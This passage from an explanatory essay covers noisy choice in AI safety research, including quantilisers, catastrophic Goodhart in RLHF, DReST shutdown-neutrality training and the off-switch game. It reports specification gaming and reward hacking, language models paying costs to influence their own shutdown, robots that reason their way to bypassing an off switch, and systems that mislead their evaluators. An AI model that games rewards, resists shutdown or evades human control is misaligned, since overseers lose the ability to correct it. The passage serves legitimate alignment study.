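f(A | u) ≤ f(φᵢA | φᵢu)

for every reward function u in some collection that contains all its own permutations. In other words, if we move the reward from A to one of its copies, training is at least as likely to lead to the copy as it was to lead to A. Then at least n times as many permuted reward functions make B more likely than A as make it less likely. The proof is the same as for Boltzmann choice, with random training in place of a random decision.

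Turner's example is a small Q-learning agent that can go up, right or down. One of the three states it can reach gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. The agent starts with very low estimates for all three actions and tries actions 100 times, using ε-greedy exploration. Suppose it explores on 10% of its steps, each time picking one of the two actions it doesn't currently favour. The chance that it never tries the rewarded action is then ⅔ × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.4%, and in that case it is equally likely to learn either of the other two actions. Changing which state gives the reward therefore changes what the agent learns, and two of the three possible placements lead it to go up or right rather than down.

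The condition can fail if some states are much harder to find. Suppose the agent has a trillion actions. Two lead to the right-hand state, and the rest are split equally between the other two states. In 100 attempts, the agent has at most about a one in five billion chance of reaching the right-hand state, so placing the reward there has almost no effect on training. With unlimited exploration, the agent would eventually find that state and the symmetry would return.

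Turner and Tadepalli give a similar contrast from Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards designers assign to items. Designers can probably direct Go-Explore, a later algorithm that records how to return to places it has found, to a much wider range of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. But designers could also aim a more retargetable method at accepting shutdown, if they know how to specify it. Whether greater retargetability is dangerous therefore depends on how well designers can choose and check the target.

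Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar alongside those of Turner and his coauthors, and describes it as building on the same model. Such results still need evidence about actual training. Nobody can test every reward function, but researchers can change the rewards in simulated environments and check whether the trained policies change to match. If they don't for reasonable objectives, retargetability at the level of training can't explain any power-seeking those policies show.

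## Is a noisy chooser safer than a maximiser?

Noise makes an agent safer only if its utility function is wrong and most of its random choices are harmless. Raising the temperature never increases the agent's expected utility, so any benefit must come from something the utility function leaves out. Designers can get much more protection by limiting how far the agent departs from behaviour they already trust.

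### When the highest score is a mistake

Designers often can't write down everything they want, so they give an agent a simpler proxy. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites an agent trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which travelled in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Maximisers are prone to this because an option can rank highest precisely because of an error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the options to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but a hard search for the best score might find only bad options.

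Suppose an agent has one loophole with a score of 20 and a true utility of −100. It also has a thousand useful options, each with a score and true utility of 10, and a million useless but harmless options, each with a score and true utility of 0. The table shows what a Boltzmann-rational agent does if it chooses by the score.

| Temperature | Takes the loophole | Does something useful | Does something useless | Average true utility |
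|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (maximiser) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.002 | −95 |
| 1.45 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | −30 |
| 2.6 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Noise protects this agent from the loophole but makes the agent nearly useless. The best average true utility at any temperature is about 0.24, although a thousand options are worth 10 each. The loophole remains the most likely single option at every temperature because it has the highest score. It becomes rare only because the other options vastly outnumber it.

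We can state exactly when noise helps. Raising β changes P(x) at the rate P(x)(EU(x) − M), as before, where M is the agent's own average. Multiplying by the true utility V(x) and summing over the options gives

d(average V)/dβ = Cov(EU, V)

The covariance is weighted by how often the agent picks each option. A little more noise therefore improves the true result only if, among the options the agent is likely to pick, those with higher scores tend to have lower true utility. This holds in the example at T = 1 but not at T = 5, where the agent rarely takes the loophole and more noise replaces useful options with useless ones.

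### Rare acts and repeated choices

If the utility function is right, noise adds a risk that a maximiser doesn't have, because every available option keeps a positive probability. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe act and a harmful act that is worth 10T less. The odds against the harmful act are e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. Over 100,000 independent choices, the agent takes it 4.5 times on average, and the chance that it does so at least once is

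1 − (1 − 1/22,027)^100,000 ≈ 0.99

As with repeated chances to shut down, a slightly larger utility gap offsets many more choices. Keeping the risk below 1% takes a gap of about 16T for 100,000 choices and about 25T for a billion, so the risk seems manageable when the utility function correctly scores an act as disastrous. If the function omits a harm, there is no such gap to keep that harm rare.

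The calculation also assumes that the agent makes a new draw each time. If it drew once and repeated the result 100,000 times, it would still take the harmful act 4.5 times per run on average, but only because about one run in 22,000 would consist entirely of harmful acts. For an irreversible harm, where only the first occurrence matters, this agent would be far safer than one that makes a new draw each time.

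How either agent compares with a maximiser depends on how likely the utility function is to be wrong. Suppose that with probability ε it wrongly puts the harmful act 10T above the safe one, and otherwise puts it 10T below. A maximiser then does harm on a single choice with probability ε. If p is the small probability of a random mistake, the Boltzmann-rational agent does harm with probability

ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p = ε + p(1 − 2ε)

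With two options, this is lower than ε only if ε is above one half, and in that case the designers could do better by reversing the utility function than by adding noise.

With more options, a random mistake may be much more likely to land on something harmless. At a very high temperature, the agent does harm about as often as if it picked from the list at random. Whether this is safer than maximising depends on how many harmful options the list contains and how finely the modeller has divided them, as with the buses and the paraphrases.

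### Starting from trusted behaviour

Designers can replace the blind pick with a reference policy π₀, such as an estimate of what a sensible person would do. Writing u(x) for expected utility, the agent then chooses x with probability

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(u(x)/T) / Σ π₀(c) exp(u(c)/T)

This is Ortega and Braun's rule for an agent that pays to move away from its default. It limits how much the agent can raise the probability of any act. The exponential in the numerator is at most exp(u_max/T), where u_max is the highest utility of any option. The denominator is a weighted average of such exponentials, so it is at least exp(u_min/T). Dividing one by the other gives

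π(x) ≤ π₀(x) · exp((u_max − u_min)/T)

With a utility range of 10 and T = 1, the agent is at most about 22,000 times more likely to take any given act than the reference policy is. If the reference policy takes an act once in a billion choices, the agent takes it at most about once in 45,000 choices. The agent never takes an act that has zero probability under the reference policy. The bound holds however wrong the utility function is, provided its values stay within the range.

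In the loophole example, suppose the reference policy does something useful half the time, takes the loophole once in a million choices, and otherwise does something useless. At T = 2, the agent does something useful 99.3% of the time and takes the loophole 0.03% of the time, for an average true utility of 9.9. Without the reference policy, the average was no higher than 0.24 at any temperature. The temperature still matters, since at T = 1 the agent takes the loophole 4% of the time and the average falls to 5.4.

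### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits its departure from a base distribution more directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it crashes the market. A q-quantiliser ranks the options by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. When q is 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to options that the base distribution could produce.

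The top fraction has a total probability of q, so sampling from it divides the probability of each option in it by q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one the designers haven't thought of, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This limit is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

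No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. To see why, suppose only one option does any harm. Under the guarantee, that option can become at most 1/q times as likely. Since any option could be the harmful one, the same cap applies to all of them. An agent maximises expected utility under these caps by raising the highest-ranked option to its limit, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantiliser does.

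The next table compares quantilisers with the exponential rule when the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Rule | Guaranteed limit on the increase in any act's probability | Largest increase in this example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, T = 1 | 22,000 times | 10 times | 9.0 |
| Exponential, T = 2.17 | 100 times | 4.7 times | 7.9 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10 times | 10 times | 9.5 |
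| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 100 times | 100 times | 9.95 |

The exponential rule comes close to its limit only if almost all of the reference policy's behaviour scores near the bottom of the range. Here it increases no act's probability more than tenfold at T = 1, but the quantiliser with the same maximum increase scores higher on average. The quantiliser's limit also doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, because only the ranking affects its choice. In the loophole example, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes the loophole once in 10,000 choices and has an average true utility of 9.99.

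MIRI suggests that a quantiliser might also be less likely to seize resources or hand its decisions to a maximiser if such acts are very unlikely under the base distribution. This protection depends on the base distribution, because the power-seeking theorem described earlier applies to quantilisers with a uniform one.

### What the cost limit leaves out

Average harm can be low because large harms and benefits cancel out. Suppose half of people's ordinary acts have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. Copying people then does no net harm on average. But if the top 1% of acts by score all come from the harmful half, a 0.01-quantiliser does 100 in harm every time. This doesn't violate the limit, because ordinary acts do an average harm of 50 when we ignore the benefits, and the limit is 100 times that, or 5,000.

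Carey divides true performance into the score and an unstated part, and assumes that people's demonstrations do adequately on the unstated part on average. Quantilising then gives the best worst-case guarantee if there is a limit to how much the score can underestimate performance. Otherwise, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better one.

He also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In the first, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, so an agent trained on it stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish line. In the second, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, which made it fall over. In the third, video pinball, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilisers learned from 901, 3,835 and 380 human demonstrations respectively.

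The quantilisers had better true performance than the optimisers in all three tasks. But only the robot quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than an agent that simply imitated the demonstrations, and in the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. Much of the safety in these experiments seems to have come from the demonstrations, with ranking by score helping in one task.

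Repeated decisions weaken the limit much more. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent picks an act from a particular 1% of the base distribution three times in a row. An agent that samples from the base distribution does this once in a million attempts. If those acts have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantiliser that makes each decision separately does it on every attempt. If it ranked and sampled whole three-step plans instead, the probability of disaster would be at most one in 10,000. The exponential rule has the same weakness, because its limit also multiplies with each decision. Planning everything at once would solve this, but the agent could not then change its decisions as events unfold.

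*Embedded Agency* raises the practical questions of where a trusted base distribution would come from and how designers would choose the acceptable level of risk. Pushing the quantiliser harder appears to improve its performance while the risk grows, and the failure may be sudden. A quantiliser also has no special reason to remain one when it modifies itself, or to make any agent it builds a quantiliser.

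### Drawing again until something useful happens

Turner points out that the base distribution has to be safe among the plans that do something interesting, not just safe to sample from once. If most of its plans do nothing interesting, the operators will probably discard them and draw again.

For example, suppose 999 plans in 1,000 have no noticeable effect. Of the rest, nine in ten are useful and safe, and one in ten gives the agent control of something it shouldn't have. A single draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If the operators keep drawing until a plan has a noticeable effect, the chance of harm rises to one in ten, even though the base distribution and the utility function are the same.

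Redrawing has the same effect as quantilising a second time. If the operators wait for an event with probability s, each plan can become up to 1/s times as likely, which is 1,000 times in the example. They can estimate this factor by counting the draws they discard. We can infer little about a system's risk from a published value of q unless its operators also report how often they reran it.

### Errors with heavy tails

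The limit for the exponential rule depends on the range of the utility function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can go wrong when that range is unlimited. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is a positive number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When an exact optimum exists, it follows the reference-policy rule with T equal to β.

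The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The important property of X is how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

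The construction takes a model that behaves almost exactly like the original but occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. If it produces outputs with rewards above t with probability 10/t, the average reward rises by at least 10. The table shows the KL divergence for a heavy tail, where the original model's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and for a light tail, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Reward threshold t | How often the new model exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
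|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks toward zero while the gain stays the same. This works for any number in place of 10, so the reward can rise without limit with almost no penalty. If V is light-tailed, a model this close to the original can't have a much higher average V. The trained model then has a huge reward but is no more useful than it was before training, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. More noise doesn't solve the problem, because with an unbounded heavy tail the sum in the denominator of the reference-policy rule is infinite at every temperature.

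Other models also achieve a high reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that training may well find those instead. Their theorem shows that the penalty can't rule out this failure, but it doesn't show that the failure will happen every time. They think it is more likely in setups that hold the divergence at a fixed level, because making rare cheating more extreme then raises the reward more than improving ordinary answers does.

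The penalty works much better if V and the error are independent and both light-tailed. As the developers weaken it, the average true utility grows without limit, provided that V has no upper limit. This result depends on independence. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, but only on outputs whose V is between −1 and 1. The highest rewards then come mostly from mediocre outputs with large errors. Selecting harder for reward brings the average V back to zero, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V.

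Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for quantilisers, modelled as agents that pick at random among everything above a reward threshold. When the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true utility back to where it started. The 1/q limit on harm still holds, but the agent takes on extra risk for no gain.

To see what tails occur in practice, they examined two openly available reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. The larger model's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, but its rewards for 16,000 outputs from a chat model also looked roughly normal. They then searched for sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have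 added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13.

This is moderately reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also doesn't show that the errors are independent of V. A 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising small reward models too hard makes the true result worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on true utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF so far.

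One remedy is to bound the reward, which restores the limit derived above. If the reward stays between −1 and 1 and T is 1, no output can become more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely. But at T = 0.1 the factor is about 500 million, so the bound helps only if the temperature isn't too small relative to it. Bounding can also create an error when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

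### Designs that randomise on purpose

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's 2025 proposal for AI systems that maximise long-term human power uses soft maximisation, so the AI doesn't always take the action it rates best. This could help if their measure of power has a flaw that an extreme action would exploit. Soft maximisation alone wouldn't limit how likely a harmful action can become, so it would be safer to combine it with a reference policy or a ban on particular actions.

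The grid-world agents described earlier, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley and his co-authors, randomise more narrowly, over how long they keep running. Under a condition called POST, an agent may have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect one or three coins in a short game, or three or five in a long one. It should prefer three coins to one in the short game and five to three in the long one, but have no preference between any short game and any long one.

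No utility function can represent these preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, a long game with three coins and a long game with five would both have the same utility as a short game with one coin, and therefore the same utility as each other. But the agent prefers five coins to three. So this agent isn't Boltzmann-rational, even if it chooses between the lengths with equal probability. A Boltzmann-rational agent that values each coin at T would choose a long game with five coins over a short one with three by odds of 7.4 to 1, and adding coins to the long game would raise the odds.

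Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that POST and some further conditions imply a form of neutrality. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* explains that a neutral agent never sacrifices anything to make one trajectory length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown usually requires some sacrifice, so a neutral agent shouldn't do it.

The researchers train such agents with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), described in an earlier paper by Thornley and colleagues, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. The agent plays a series of short episodes that look identical to it. In each one, it earns a preliminary reward for pursuing its goal well, and the training procedure reduces that reward according to how often the agent has already chosen the same trajectory length in the series.

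Suppose an agent chooses between a short and a long game in each episode. Perfect play earns 1, and each earlier choice of the same length halves the reward. Over four episodes, an agent that always chooses the long game earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛, or about 1.88. One that chooses it 90% of the time earns 2.19 on average, and one that tosses a fair coin earns 2.73. The agent can't deliberately alternate between the lengths because it can't tell the episodes apart, so its best option is to toss a fair coin. It still has a reason to play well, because the discount multiplies whatever it earns.

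The earlier experiments used only simple agents in grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and to two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the language models in situations unlike those in training, where a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

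| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Share of prompts on which influencing it was the likeliest option, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The method clearly changed what the models did in unfamiliar situations, but a 0.30 probability of influencing shutdown is still far too high for a safeguard. If a model had ten independent opportunities to influence its shutdown and took each with that probability, it would take at least one 97% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from random choice. If the developers always took the model's most likely option, Qwen would influence shutdown on about 1% of the prompts and Llama on almost none.

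## What changes when the human is the noisy chooser?

When the person an AI system serves chooses noisily, their mistakes give the system a reason to overrule that person, even if its only goal is to satisfy their preferences. The same mistakes also help the system infer those preferences.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can take the action immediately for a payoff of U, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Disabling the off switch counts as taking the action immediately, since in both cases the robot bypasses the human.

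The human knows U and allows the action with probability π(U). The robot's incentive to defer is the expected utility of deferring minus that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational human blocks the action when U is negative and allows it otherwise. The robot then never loses by deferring, and it gains if it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

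Suppose the robot thinks the action's value U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.6, because the human blocks every harmful action. The robot benefits from deferring only because the human's decision depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring would be a mixture of acting and switching off, so it could never be worth more than the better of the two.

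Now suppose the human follows the Boltzmann rule. They allow a good action with probability s = 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)) and a bad one with probability 1 − s, so deferring is worth

0.6s − 0.4(1 − s) = s − 0.4

At T = 1, s is about 0.73 and deferring is worth 0.33, still better than 0.2. The robot stops deferring when s falls below 0.6, which happens when T rises above 1/ln 1.5, or about 2.5.

More generally, if the robot assigns a probability q of at least one half to the action being good, acting is worth 2q − 1 and deferring is worth s + q − 1. The robot therefore defers only if s is greater than q, meaning the human is more likely than the robot to judge the action correctly.

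| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Highest temperature at which it defers |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 |

A robot that is certain won't defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. But by the same reasoning, a robot that is certain and wrong won't defer either.

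### High stakes don't guarantee deference

A Boltzmann-rational human rarely makes a mistake that loses much utility. If the action in the example were worth +10 or −10, the robot would defer at temperatures up to about 25. But a robot may not always defer when a lot is at stake, because the possible gains and losses can be very different in size.

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.999 and −100 otherwise. At T = 1, the human would almost certainly block the disaster, but would also block the useful action 27% of the time. Deferring is therefore worth only 0.73, while acting is worth about 0.90, so the robot acts. It would defer if it thought the chance of disaster was above about 0.27%, so choosing correctly depends on estimating a very small probability accurately.

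Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term is what it gains because the human's decision depends on U, and this gain increases with the robot's uncertainty. For example, suppose μ = 1 and the human's error in judging U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If σ is 1, Δ is about −0.02 and the robot acts. If σ is 2, Δ is about 0.32 and the robot defers.

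Designers could therefore make a robot more deferential by increasing its uncertainty, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations with customers whose preferences the robot could observe only roughly, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Increasing its uncertainty beyond that level strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the customer, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

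Deferring also reduces the robot's uncertainty. In the original example at T = 1, one approval from the human raises the robot's confidence in the action from 0.6 to about 0.80, which is higher than the 0.73 chance that the human judges correctly. If the same decision came up again, the robot would act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the related problem that a robot able to learn about U in other ways may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

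### A robot that learns preferences first

In the off-switch game, the robot's initial beliefs about U are given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot forms them. The human first sends a message containing their choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate the human's utility function, then decides whether to implement a new option, keep the status quo or defer. The earlier *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treated an irrational human as one who always picks the worse option, which Benavoli and colleagues find counterintuitive. In their model, the human makes normally distributed errors in judging each option, both in the message and in the final decision.

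The results match those of the original game:

| | Robot is certain of the human's utilities | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Noisy human | Deferring is never best | Depends on the noise and the uncertainty |

If asking the human reduces utility even slightly, the tie in the first cell breaks, and a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

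Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 robots that each learned from 30 noisy choices, using four methods of estimating utilities. One method kept only the most likely utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and robots using it never deferred. Robots using the other three methods, which kept a range of possibilities, sometimes deferred. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't use models that give no measure of uncertainty. This is good advice for building robots that decide by calculating the value of deferring. The simulation adds little evidence about other systems, though, because the result follows directly from the table. Designers can also require a system to ask for permission.

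### Options that people can't compare

A person can also look noisy without making any mistakes. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human cares about two things and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. When they must choose, they weigh the two as seems right at that moment, and the weights vary.

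Suppose a person rates options on honesty and kindness, and the weight they put on honesty varies around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Option x scores 9 for honesty and 1 for kindness, and y scores 1 and 9. The person chooses x whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 69% of the time. They always choose an option that scores 5 on both over one that scores 4 on both. At the average weights, the options' weighted scores differ by 0.8 in the first case and 1 in the second. No single temperature can produce both a 69% choice rate at a difference of 0.8 and complete consistency at a difference of 1.

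A robot that treats this variation as error and is certain of the average weights will never defer. Benavoli and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the human can say that neither option is better and the robot represents the two utilities separately. No alternative is then clearly better than deferring to a rational human. They criticise the usual way of collecting preferences for training language models because it forces people to pick a winner.

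Benavoli and colleagues propose that obeying a shutdown command should take absolute priority over the robot's task. They also assume that the human's noise affects only judgements about the task. The robot then has no reason to weigh the human's reliability against its own, but a self-driving car would have to obey a toddler who told it to shut down. They argue that the surrounding systems must make shutdown safe, as a qualified pilot does when an autopilot switches off.

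### What noisy choices reveal

Whether a robot's confidence is justified depends on how well it can infer utilities from choices. As the log-odds formula showed, noisy choices reveal the strength of a preference as well as its direction, so we can use them to predict choices between gambles.

Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and 3, so if C is worth 0, B is worth 3T and A is worth 4T, where T is the temperature. A coin flip between A and C is worth 2T, so the person should prefer a guaranteed B to the coin flip. With a maximiser, we could learn this only by offering it gambles.

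When developers fit a reward function r to human feedback on a language model's answers, they assume that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, usually known as the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts r to maximise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all the comparisons. If n people out of N prefer a, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is

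r(a) − r(b) = (1/β) ln( n/(N − n) )

If 73 of 100 judgements favour a and β = 1, the estimated gap is about 1, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.4. If all 100 favour a, the formula gives an infinite gap, so developers need another assumption to keep the estimate finite. The margin of error also assumes that the judgements are independent. If one person supplied all 100 and kept repeating an early decision, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's model of persistent habits, the judgements after the first would add little information.

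*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* applies the rule to many other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and corrections. It treats each one as a noisy choice from the things the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen to do so rather than let it continue. This lets a system combine different kinds of evidence about one reward function, but the designer has to know what the alternatives were. If a person never noticed the best option, a system that assumes they considered it will conclude that they didn't want it.

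### When a bias looks like a preference

The Bradley–Terry model treats choosing the worse answer as random error. People also make errors that consistently favour one side. In the Linda problem, an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, who was concerned with social justice as a student. Most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller.

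Suppose 80% of the people who compare two of a language model's answers prefer the wrong one. At β = 1, the fitted reward is ln 4 (about 1.39) higher for the wrong answer. Collecting more ratings makes this estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. Lowering β to allow for less reliable raters doesn't help. At β = 0.1, the gap grows to 13.9, because when choices are assumed to be noisier, it takes a larger difference in reward to produce the same 80%.

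It would be better to learn people's errors from their choices, but the choices are ambiguous. A person who usually picks the better option behaves exactly like someone with the opposite utilities who usually picks the worse one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring the simplest overall explanation isn't enough to separate a person's goals from their errors. Separating them also requires some outside knowledge about human mistakes.

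### Setting β for each comparison

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* takes this outside knowledge from a language model. For each comparison, the model estimates the probability D that the answer the person chose reflects a cognitive bias. The training procedure then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. A suspicious choice gets a β near 0 and so has little influence on the reward function.

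Using different values of β for different choices can reverse the fitted preference, unlike changing β equally for all of them. Suppose three people choose a biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer. The fitted reward favours the correct answer if the β for that choice is more than three times the β for each of the others, as with values of 0.9 and 0.1.

The main experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers simulated human choices by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set fraction of cases. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B answered correctly 42.4% of the time. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

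| Biased choices for each correct one | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better in the three-to-one case, as the arithmetic above suggests. Performance on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, hardly changed.

The method's benefit depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. On the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. On the four where the judge was close to guessing, the improvement was at most one percentage point. The judge was also given 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it was consistently wrong. The experiment shows that the method can overcome a biased majority when the judge is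 fairly reliable, but it doesn't test whether the method works on real people's biases.

In this method, β measures how much the developers trust a person's choice, rather than how noisy the person is. That seems reasonable for a question with a provably correct answer, but many comparisons concern tone, politics or what advice to give, where a bias is much harder to separate from a preference. The paper acknowledges that a language model risks being paternalistic when it reinterprets what people say they want.

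### How wrong can the inferred reward be?

Some errors in the model of the human are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that assuming the wrong β doesn't change how the inferred reward function ranks policies, as long as the true β is constant. The wrong β only rescales the inferred utilities.

This result no longer helps when the temperature varies between choices. Suppose C, B and A are worth 0, 1 and 3, and a person chooses between A and B at T = 2 but between B and C at T = 0.5. The log-odds of choosing the better option are then 1 and 2. An observer who assumes that T = 1 throughout infers utilities of 0 for C, 2 for B and 3 for A, and wrongly concludes that the person would prefer B to a coin flip between A and C.

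Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that other small errors can be much more serious. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are exact opposites. If the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the Boltzmann rule or any other continuous model predicts, no one can guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is less than 1.

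A person chooses A over B 50.5% of the time if A is better by 0.02T, where T is the temperature, and 49.5% of the time if B is better by the same amount. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference when the true preference is this weak. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the negative result to the model that treats the human as a perfect maximiser.

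These are worst cases, and the distance ignores how strong the preferences are. Each time a system confuses two options that differ by 0.02T, the person loses only 0.02T. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that less demanding measures or limits on the possible reward functions might allow weaker guarantees. Still, a system that optimised hard for a reversed preference would repeat the mistake at every opportunity.

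A slightly incorrect discount factor can also cause large errors. A person with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent to paying 99 now for 100 one step later, and remains indifferent if both amounts are a million times larger. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.98 can explain this indifference only by inferring a cost of 98. When a system evaluates the inferred rewards using the correct factor, the trade appears to make a profit of 1, or a million in the larger version. The person's behaviour doesn't limit the size of such trades, so the error can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for an observer who is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world.

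They conclude that developers should use inferred rewards cautiously, check them carefully and combine them with other evidence. In the off-switch game, a robot therefore shouldn't become certain of a person's utilities just because it has observed many choices. More data reduces the uncertainty within the robot's model of the person, but not the uncertainty about whether that model is right.

### Judging only what one can see

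People may also choose sensibly but with incomplete information. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lists this as a known problem with human feedback, because a system can exploit its evaluators' incomplete information by misleading them.

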